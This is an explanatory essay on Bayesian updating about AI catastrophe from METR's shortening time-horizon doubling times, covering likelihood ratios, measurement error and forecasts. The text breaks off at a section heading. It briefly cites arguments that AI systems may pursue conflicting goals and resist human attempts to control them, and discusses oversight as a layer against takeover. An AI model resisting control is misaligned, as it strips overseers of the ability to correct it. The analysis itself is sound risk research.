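# Bayesian updating on AI catastrophe from shortening capability doubling times

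## Odds, likelihood ratios and what a doubling time measures

Bayesian updating is a method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts with a credence, the probability someone assigns to a claim. How far the credence should move depends on how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Measured AI capabilities now double in less time than they did in early 2025, and people disagree about what this implies for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which many of them call "doom". One person may think the trend makes catastrophe more likely, while another thinks it only means that advanced AI will arrive sooner. Bayes' rule cannot settle this disagreement by itself, but it does show which judgements the two must be making differently.

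### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Write D for the catastrophe and E for the evidence. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives P(D | E), the probability of D given E, as P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E). The same formula holds for "not D". Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

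odds(D | E) = odds(D) × P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, because even startling news is not evidence about a catastrophe if it was equally probable with or without one coming.

Alan Turing called this multiplier the "factor in favour of a hypothesis", according to his wartime assistant Good (1979) in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. Turing worked with its logarithm, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence for the claim, 4 is two bits, and 1/2 is minus one bit.

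Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example in which either Andrew or Betty, at even odds, will collect a friend from the airport. A blue car is already waiting, and it honks. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive the blue car (minus one bit for Betty), Betty is four times as likely to honk (plus two), and she is twice as likely to be there already (plus one). The total is two bits, so the odds are 4 to 1 for Betty, a probability of 80%. Adding the bits works only because the three observations are independent, an assumption that Arbital states and that indicators of AI progress rarely satisfy.

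### Time horizon and doubling time

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. If the doubling time T stays constant, the horizon grows exponentially, and after a time t it equals its starting value multiplied by 2 to the power t/T. Growth is faster than exponential only if T keeps shrinking. A single drop in T may be a one-time change of pace, with exponential growth before and after.

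A doubling time is a rate, and it gives a date only once someone names a target. If a system has a horizon of 20 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon must grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That is about 40 months if each doubling takes six months, and 27 if each takes four. The shorter doubling time therefore leaves about 13 fewer months to prepare. The calculation doesn't show whether a 2,000-hour system is dangerous, or whether people would have made any use of the extra 13 months.

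### What counts as doom, and by when

Published definitions of the bad outcome differ widely. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) count only events that kill all or almost all humans. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a window of a few thousand years and count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but people still run their own lives. They also mention a looser definition, the death of millions or more, for readers who prefer it.

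Popular usage is wider still. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer of September 2026, notes that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It then lists estimates that share no definition or end date, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is on the list, calls all such numbers wild guesses. Cappelen and colleagues count a future in which AI systems govern and humans live freely under them as survival, but some of the people on such a list count it as doom.

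A forecast's end date matters especially when the evidence concerns speed. Faster progress can move a catastrophe from 2045 to 2034 without making it more probable overall. That should substantially raise an estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2035, but it should not change an estimate of the chance that one ever happens. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore report quite different updates because their forecasts cover different periods.

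### From speed to catastrophe

No one dies because a line on a graph got steeper. Speed bears on catastrophe through intermediate facts, chiefly when powerful AI arrives and how much preparation precedes it: safety research, regulation, and practice with weaker systems. Call each combination of such facts a world, and write s for it. The likelihood ratio then becomes

[sum over s of P(E | s) × P(s | D)] / [sum over s of P(E | s) × P(s | not D)]

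The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence averaged over possible worlds, with each world weighted by its probability if the catastrophe happens. The denominator averages the same probabilities, but weights each world by its probability if the catastrophe does not happen. The ratio therefore depends on how far the two sets of weights differ.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose powerful AI arrives either soon, after little preparation (the fast world), or later (the slow world). Someone gives the fast world a probability of 0.4, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one. The overall risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. Now a measurement comes in that is twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one.

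- If the catastrophe happens, the fast world has probability 0.08 / 0.11 = 0.727, and the slow world 0.273.
- If it does not happen, the fast world has probability 0.32 / 0.89 = 0.360, and the slow world 0.640.
- The likelihood ratio is (2 × 0.727 + 0.273) / (2 × 0.360 + 0.640), or about 1.27.

The risk rises from 11% to about 13.6%. One bit of evidence about speed yields about a third of a bit about catastrophe. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives a factor of about 5/4 as the smallest change in odds that human judgement can perceive, so this update is just above the threshold.

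Better measurement of speed can raise the likelihood ratio for catastrophe to at most about 2.02, because the risk is 20% even if the world is certainly fast. Evidence ten times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one already gives 1.78. Certainty that the world is slow would give 0.43, so in this example conclusive evidence of slowness would change the odds by a slightly larger factor than conclusive evidence of speed.

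A short identity explains the weakening. With two worlds, the change in risk equals the difference in risk between them multiplied by the change in credence for the fast one. Here the difference is 15 percentage points and the credence rises from 40% to 57%, so the risk moves by 0.15 × 0.17, or 2.6 points. Both factors are less than 1, so their product is smaller than either. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) uses a product of the same kind to prove that if one fact supports a second, and the second supports a third, then the first supports the third, provided the first and third are independent given the second.

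The sum over worlds assumes that, once the world is fixed, the measurement gives no further information about catastrophe. This assumption can fail if a trend could steepen either because companies bought more chips or because AI systems had begun to do AI research, and the second cause is more dangerous at the same speed. The fast world then has to be split in two, by cause, before the formula applies. Schum and Martin found in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* that when such independence fails, a chain of inference may not favour guilt as a whole even if every step does.

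Schum and Martin mainly study inference through stages. If a witness testifies that the defendant's car was near the crime, the court must judge in turn whether the car was there, whether the defendant was there, and whether the defendant did it. Schum and Martin insist on separating the testimony from the event it reports. A published doubling time is testimony in this sense, and the true pace of progress is the event. They show that when each stage depends only on the next, the whole inference is no stronger than its weakest stage, wherever that stage falls.

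Suppose we add a measurement stage to the invented example. A published trend is ten times as likely if progress has truly accelerated as if it has not, and true acceleration has a probability of 0.6 in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one. The likelihood ratio of 10 for "progress has accelerated" then falls to 1.73 for "the world is fast" and 1.21 for "there will be a catastrophe". A better measurement that raised the first ratio to 20 would barely change the last one, because the evidence weakens in the later steps from acceleration to a fast world and from a fast world to catastrophe.

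Lazic (2024) calls skipping the later stages "the ultimate issue error". Investigators commit it when they treat the probability that a suspect left a fingerprint as the probability that the suspect is guilty. Lazic argues that researchers make the same mistake when they treat the probability that a parameter has a certain value as the probability of a hypothesis. A doubling time is a parameter, so someone can be 95% sure that it has shortened and still have good reason to move their credence in catastrophe by only two percentage points.

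### How much depends on the person updating

In the simplest uses of Bayes' rule, two people with different starting odds can share one likelihood ratio. But "catastrophe" covers many worlds, so P(E | D) depends on how someone spreads their credence among them. Two people who agree on how probable the measurement is in each world can still reach different ratios. Good recalls that the wartime codebreakers sometimes needed a theorem on weighted averages of factors when their hypotheses were not simple.

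The figures below are all invented. In every row the evidence is twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one.

| Credence in fast world | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Risk before | Risk after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 5% | 11.0% | 13.6% | 1.27 |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 15% | 10% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 1.08 |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
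| 40% | 5% | 20% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 20% | 1% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 1.43 |

Someone who already expected a fast world (second row) updates less on a fast trend than the person in the first row, but still ends up with a higher estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks both worlds are equally dangerous does not change their estimate. Someone who believes that early AI is safer, perhaps because it arrives while systems are still easy to contain, lowers theirs. The last row might describe a forecast with a near end date, before which the slow world has hardly had time to produce a catastrophe.

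So a person who reports a large update from a shorter doubling time must think the risk of catastrophe differs sharply between worlds where AI capabilities grow quickly and worlds where they grow slowly, and must not have been confident before the measurement that growth was fast.

### Several indicators of one trend

A shorter doubling time usually appears in the same months as higher benchmark scores, reports from engineers that AI writes more of their code, and earlier dates from forecasters. Good states that multiplying the likelihood ratios for such items, which is the same as adding their weights of evidence, requires the items to be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Indicators of the same underlying progress are not independent in this way, and the dependence is especially strong when forecasters moved their dates because of the published trend.

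The invented example shows the mistake. Three indicators, each twice as likely in the fast world, would each have a likelihood ratio of 1.27 for catastrophe. Multiplying them gives 1.27 cubed, or 2.05, but certainty of the fast world gives only 2.02. Multiplying therefore treats three modest hints as stronger evidence of catastrophe than proof of the fast world.

The correct method is to work out how likely the indicators are together in each world, and then convert the result into a ratio for catastrophe. If the three indicators are independent within each world, together they are eight times as likely in the fast world, and the ratio for catastrophe is 1.73. If they are three readings of one fact, the second and third add nothing and the ratio stays at 1.27. Real indicators fall somewhere between these two cases.

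Schum and Martin distinguish two forms of this redundancy. Two witnesses may report the same event or, less obviously, different events, one of which makes the other likely anyway. For example, after a credible witness has placed the defendant at the scene, a second witness who found the defendant's coat there adds little. Double-counting causes the largest error when the first witness is highly credible, because the second report then adds almost nothing. Similarly, once we have a good measurement of AI progress, weaker measurements add less.

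They also found that participants who had to combine a large body of testimony in their heads overvalued the redundant parts and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroborating. These inconsistencies did not occur when the researchers asked them about the same evidence in fine logical detail. This is a practical argument for writing out the worlds and the links, even when every number in them is a rough estimate.

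### Which links speed touches

Two worlds are enough to show the arithmetic, but "risk if fast" combines several separate judgements. Cappelen and colleagues separate them by describing four layers of protection through which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (cultural plateau). If powerful systems arrive, their goals may give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failure of the layers before it.

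Multiplying the layers' probabilities quickly magnifies small disagreements about each one. If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the paper's probability of doom, as it defines the term and over the few thousand years it covers, is 6.25%. The figure is about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

A shorter doubling time bears most directly on technical plateau. If it ruled that layer out completely, which is more than any trend could do, the person with 50% at every layer would raise their probability of doom from 6.25% to 12.5%. The paper also describes an "alignment fan", who gives technical plateau only a 10% chance and would go from 21.6% to 24%. The long window weakens the evidence further. Cappelen and colleagues remark that obstacles such as a shortage of training data may matter more over decades than over millennia, and the same is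 true of a burst of speed. Eighteen months of rapid progress are evidence about the next ten years, but almost no evidence about whether progress ever stops.

A shorter doubling time could make cultural plateau more or less likely. A ban needs wide agreement that AI is dangerous, and the paper quotes Amodei saying in 2024 that there was not yet an emergency, only "a line on a graph" that few people believed in. Faster progress leaves less time to reach agreement, but it might also alarm people into agreeing, particularly if it brings accidents that are serious enough to frighten governments and small enough to survive.

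The speed of AI progress affects the alignment layer least. The paper's reasons for pessimism are that companies will build systems to pursue goals that conflict with other people's, that most goals require scarce resources, and that systems may resist human attempts to control them. All of these would still hold if AI progress were half as fast. Faster progress weakens this layer only by leaving less time for research, and only if that research would have succeeded.

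The speed of capability growth bears directly on oversight. Cappelen and colleagues say that safety may struggle more to keep up when capabilities grow exponentially, but their argument depends on relative rates. When a new capability appears that existing safeguards do not cover, the danger lasts until the safeguards catch up. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, those periods of danger also get shorter, and a doubling time for capabilities alone cannot show whether that is happening.

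## METR's time-horizon trend and how firmly it shows acceleration

The best-known evidence that AI progress has sped up is METR's chart of leading AI models' time horizons against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which indicates exponential growth, but a line fitted to only the recent models is steeper than one fitted to all of them. The likelihood ratio to assign to that steepening depends on how METR estimates each point, because some errors in the estimates would look the same as acceleration.

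### From timed attempts to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt.

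METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt cannot dominate. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.

Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to its successes and failures:

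probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h / t)^β, which are even when t equals h. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, its odds on a 12-minute task are 5^0.86, or about 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%. On a five-hour task they are about 1 to 4. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as in this example.

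The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long the model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the current chart, adds that a 50% success rate rarely means an even chance on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest only on some attempts.

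Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of the models that led the field at their release. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR redraws its task families, tasks and attempts at random many times, repeats the calculation on each draw, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

### The doubling times METR has published

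Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. They said the trend might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence was thin. When they left out the shortest tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, the growth rate was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

METR (2026) rebuilt the task suite in January as Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite gave shorter doubling times for the recent past. The table shows the doubling times in days, with METR's intervals where available.

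| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 196-day figure in the right-hand column uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The average over the whole period did not change, but METR notes that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

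The drop from 165 to 131 days came mostly from METR's switch to a new task suite. On the new suite, the horizon of the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the old suite shows a 54-fold increase, or 5.7 doublings, and the new suite shows a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, over the same period. METR thinks that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall. The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely fresh set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs.

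Other estimates from the same series vary with the window. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. A few months later, METR estimated 109 days for the whole period since 2024 on the same original suite, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. In a January 2026 post on the method's limitations for METR (2026), Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months.

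The latest estimate, from METR's 20 November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The new doubling time is about half the original seven months. But at about 110 days, it is nearly the same as the January figure for models since 2024 on the original suite, and longer than the 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the shortening had therefore happened by the end of 2025, and there is little sign in METR's published numbers that it has continued since.

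### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

METR's data provide much stronger evidence that progress sped up around 2023 or 2024 than that it is still speeding up.

The strength of the evidence for acceleration since 2023 depends heavily on the task suite. This can be illustrated with ratios calculated from METR's intervals, which METR does not itself report. They compare the claim that the doubling time since 2023 was 196 days, the long-run average, with the claim that it was whatever value fits best. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the measured doubling time is normally distributed, with the spread that METR's interval implies. On the original suite, the measurement is about 2.5 times as probable under the faster, best-fitting value as under 196 days. On Time Horizon 1.1, it is about 1,800 times as probable, but that ratio falls to about 8 if the steady doubling time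 was really 162 days, the bottom of METR's interval for the whole period.

The ratio of 1,800 is too unreliable to use because it depends on the far tail of a bell curve and compares the hypothesis of a steady trend with an alternative chosen after seeing the data. A ratio between 2 and 8, or one to three bits of evidence, is easier to defend from METR's data alone.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, dates the acceleration to 2024, with growth of about threefold a year before then and tenfold after. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet begun. The trend is slower when models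 have to answer without first writing out their reasoning, which fits the post's explanation. Learning to reason at length could have produced a lasting rise in pace without making each later doubling shorter than the last.

The same post finds a matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining many benchmarks into one scale, using models tested on several of them to link the scores. To test the index for acceleration, an analyst checks whether two lines joined at a bend fit better than one straight line. Two lines always fit at least as well, and if the analyst picks the date of the bend after seeing the data, some of the improvement will be due to luck. The index is a useful check because it draws on many tests besides METR's. But it scores largely the same models, so its agreement with METR's chart is weaker evidence than agreement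 from an independent source would be.

The data could also reflect a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi allows that the public models alone could show a step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks this account fails once the chart includes the unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, raises the possibility that the recent acceleration is partly a statistical artefact, pointing to METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours.

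METR defends its exponential trend by comparing it with a straight line in hours and with a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential and reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted far better than either. But the comparison covered only models released by March 2025, before most of the rapid growth under dispute.

A later reanalysis fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they performed about equally well, with predictive scores within about 6 points of one another. A predictive score measures how well a fitted curve predicts results that were not used to fit it. For example, in a March 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the model to the rest, and scored its predictions for the missing family.

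A gap of 6 points between these predictive scores is not a good reason to prefer one of the four curves, because it could easily come from the choice of tasks. Even if the points are natural logarithms of probability, the gap should not be treated as a likelihood ratio of e^6, or about 400. A likelihood ratio compares how probable each curve made the whole dataset before being fitted to any of it, whereas a predictive score tests each curve on a small part of the data after fitting it to the rest. The predictive score therefore penalizes a curve much less for being flexible enough to bend in many directions. It is also a sum of many noisy terms, most of which concern whether a particular model passes a particular task. All four curves predict that about equally well, and only a few dozen release dates provide information about the shape of growth.

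### Errors among the longest tasks

For most purposes, an error in the human timings would matter little. If every task took twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

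Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not test. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they would for an average professional, and the chart would understate growth. Kwa reports a similar worry from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no human timings and its estimates for them could be consistently too high or too low. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions.

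METR's March post went through several such problems, and most of the corrections lower the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones:

- Until March, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistake. Fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.
- The logistic curve reacts strongly to failures on very easy tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this made its record better. The curve could now drop more steeply, which shortened the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% one.
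- On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 7 hours. Most other models moved by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference reflects how few long tasks there are.
- About 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the top horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

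This matters more over shorter windows. A 30% cut at the end of a window removes about half a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by 9% if the window seemed to contain six doublings and by a third if it seemed to contain two. The same noise that barely affects the trend since 2019 can therefore create or hide an acceleration over the latest six months.

The early end of the chart has a similar weakness. Kwa says it hardly matters to the long-run slope whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. That may be right, but the two values are 2.6 doublings apart, and all of that difference falls before 2023, so it has a much larger effect on estimates of whether the pace changed after 2023.

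METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That warning applies to Time Horizon 1.1. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but they are also the hardest tasks for METR to time people on.

### Whether every doubling is an equal gain

Even a perfectly measured horizon might exaggerate changes in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model that can do the two-minute tasks can therefore do most of the half-hour ones, and a small gain in ability doubles its horizon nearly four times. They dispute the assumption that equal multiples of task length are equal gains in ability, but not the exponential rise itself.

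Their finding bears on the timing of the acceleration. METR's January estimates put the horizon of the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at about an hour. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between those two releases, which is also when the doubling time appears to have shortened. The spacing of the tasks might account for some of the speed-up, but it cannot explain why horizons kept doubling every three or four months after passing an hour, unless the longer tasks contain flat stretches of their own.

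*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further, arguing that we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. No such scale exists for AI capability. A small gain on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Benchmark scores can rank models, but a ranking doesn't show how fast they are improving. If time horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms grow linearly, and the data give no reason to treat either as the true measure of capability.

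Lewis's objection defeats the inference from "the horizon is doubling faster" to "intelligence is accelerating", but it weakens a forecast less. Hours of human work are a real unit, and someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous at some horizon can estimate when AI will reach it without assuming that each doubling along the way is an equal gain. The forecast then depends on whether that horizon is a good marker of danger. In the previous section's terms, a measurement can be more probable in a fast world than in a slow one whatever its units are.

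### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that software can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also thinks the sample of human testers is too small and too biased to support the chart. Kwa and colleagues had raised the point about tidiness themselves, and rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but the trend over time was similar for messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers performance more than it slows improvement.

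*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using internal data on AI agents at work in Google and OpenAI. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The estimated time horizons on METR's scale, projected from Epoch's index, are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

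Some of this gap was expected. When Kwa and colleagues tried out tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's scale is closer to a contractor's time, while a company's staff probably judge a task by how long it would take them. Naam acknowledges this and puts the expected gap at up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. A constant 33-fold gap would also only delay the trend by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate.

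Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The underlying figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports success rates by task length. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

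These figures look like rapid progress, and they can be reconciled with Naam's slow-growing 80% horizon. Neither OpenAI nor Naam makes the following rough calculation. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The curve became flatter because agents improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and researchers may also have given better agents harder work of the same nominal length, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, on this reading, the horizon on real research tasks grows somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6-month doubling at 50% success, and far more slowly at 80%.

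The choice of success rate therefore matters more in the workplace than on METR's chart, where the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. It also matters for risk, because an AI that succeeds half the time on long tasks is useful for research, where someone can discard the failures, but is a poor substitute for a person where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa likewise says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

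METR has largely accepted the criticism that its tasks are too clean. It says on its chart page that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and in its November update it added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses do not show that progress on such tasks has stopped.

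Differences between fields are larger still. Kwa reports that METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The trends in other fields were also exponential, so horizons are growing quickly across many kinds of tasks, but any claim about how capable AI is "in general" depends on which tasks count.

### Where the shape of the curve matters

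METR's finding of fast growth is well supported. Doubling times between three and seven months recur across its task suites, and even in OpenAI's workplace data, where growth is slower, 50% horizons double in less than half a year. Whether the doubling time is still shrinking is much less certain, and long extrapolations depend on that more than on anything else in the chart.

The table below uses three invented growth patterns to show why. Each starts from a horizon of 27 hours, and its next doubling takes 3.6 months. The targets are 2,000 hours, as in the earlier example, and 200,000 hours, about a century of one person's work.

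| Pattern | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 17 | 27 |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 22 | 46 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 29 | 87 |

The dates at which the patterns reach the nearer target differ by a year, and the dates for the farther one differ by five years. In the first pattern, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. Yet over the previous eleven months, the faster- and slower-growing patterns each differ from the steady one by a factor of less than two, which is within METR's usual margin of error for a single model. We therefore can't distinguish the patterns with today's data, even though they lead to very different futures.

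Forecasters' models have the same sensitivity. Kwa notes that changing one parameter in the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last.

The case for continuing acceleration rests largely on a theoretical argument rather than on METR's chart. A system that could do any intellectual task a person can do, of any length, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Kwa thinks this argument is good, but it does not show when the change would happen, and METR has little data on how sharp it would be. Kwa also doubts that horizons of months or years have a definite meaning yet,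 because METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length require people to work together.

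## How forecasters moved their dates in 2025 and 2026

If METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling holds, the best public models will go from a time horizon of 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, by autumn 2028. That is about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, the same increase would take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

Both dates depend on the assumptions that the doubling time stays constant and that a 2,000-hour horizon marks an important capability, such as doing AI research without people. Forecasters dispute both assumptions.

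### How the line could bend

Growth could slow if companies run short of compute, the processing power they use to train models and run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen. They assume that a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need compute, so the efficiency of algorithms ends up growing in proportion to the growth of compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these facts imply

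growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Horizons rose with compute along similar slopes in both families, with some flattening among the largest models. The researchers then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

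A slowdown delays distant targets most, because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the slow period. In a hypothetical case where the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for a year and compute growth then halves, the 2,000-hour target moves from 22 months away to 33, and a 200,000-hour target moves from 46 months away to 81.

This argument is already somewhat weaker. Horizon growth roughly doubled in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* points out that compute growth did not, so c cannot have been constant. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic progress, which excludes AI research feedback. They say that their forecast holds only until such feedback begins. A slowdown in chip purchases after 2028 would therefore matter little to someone who expects that feedback to begin in 2027.

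The trend could also speed up. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argued on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that most big software projects are more like bundles of jobs that each take a few weeks than single year-long tasks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly may itself be a two-month task. But if it works for many projects, AI could go from 80-hour to 2,000-hour tasks much faster than the doubling time implies.

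### Later dates in 2025

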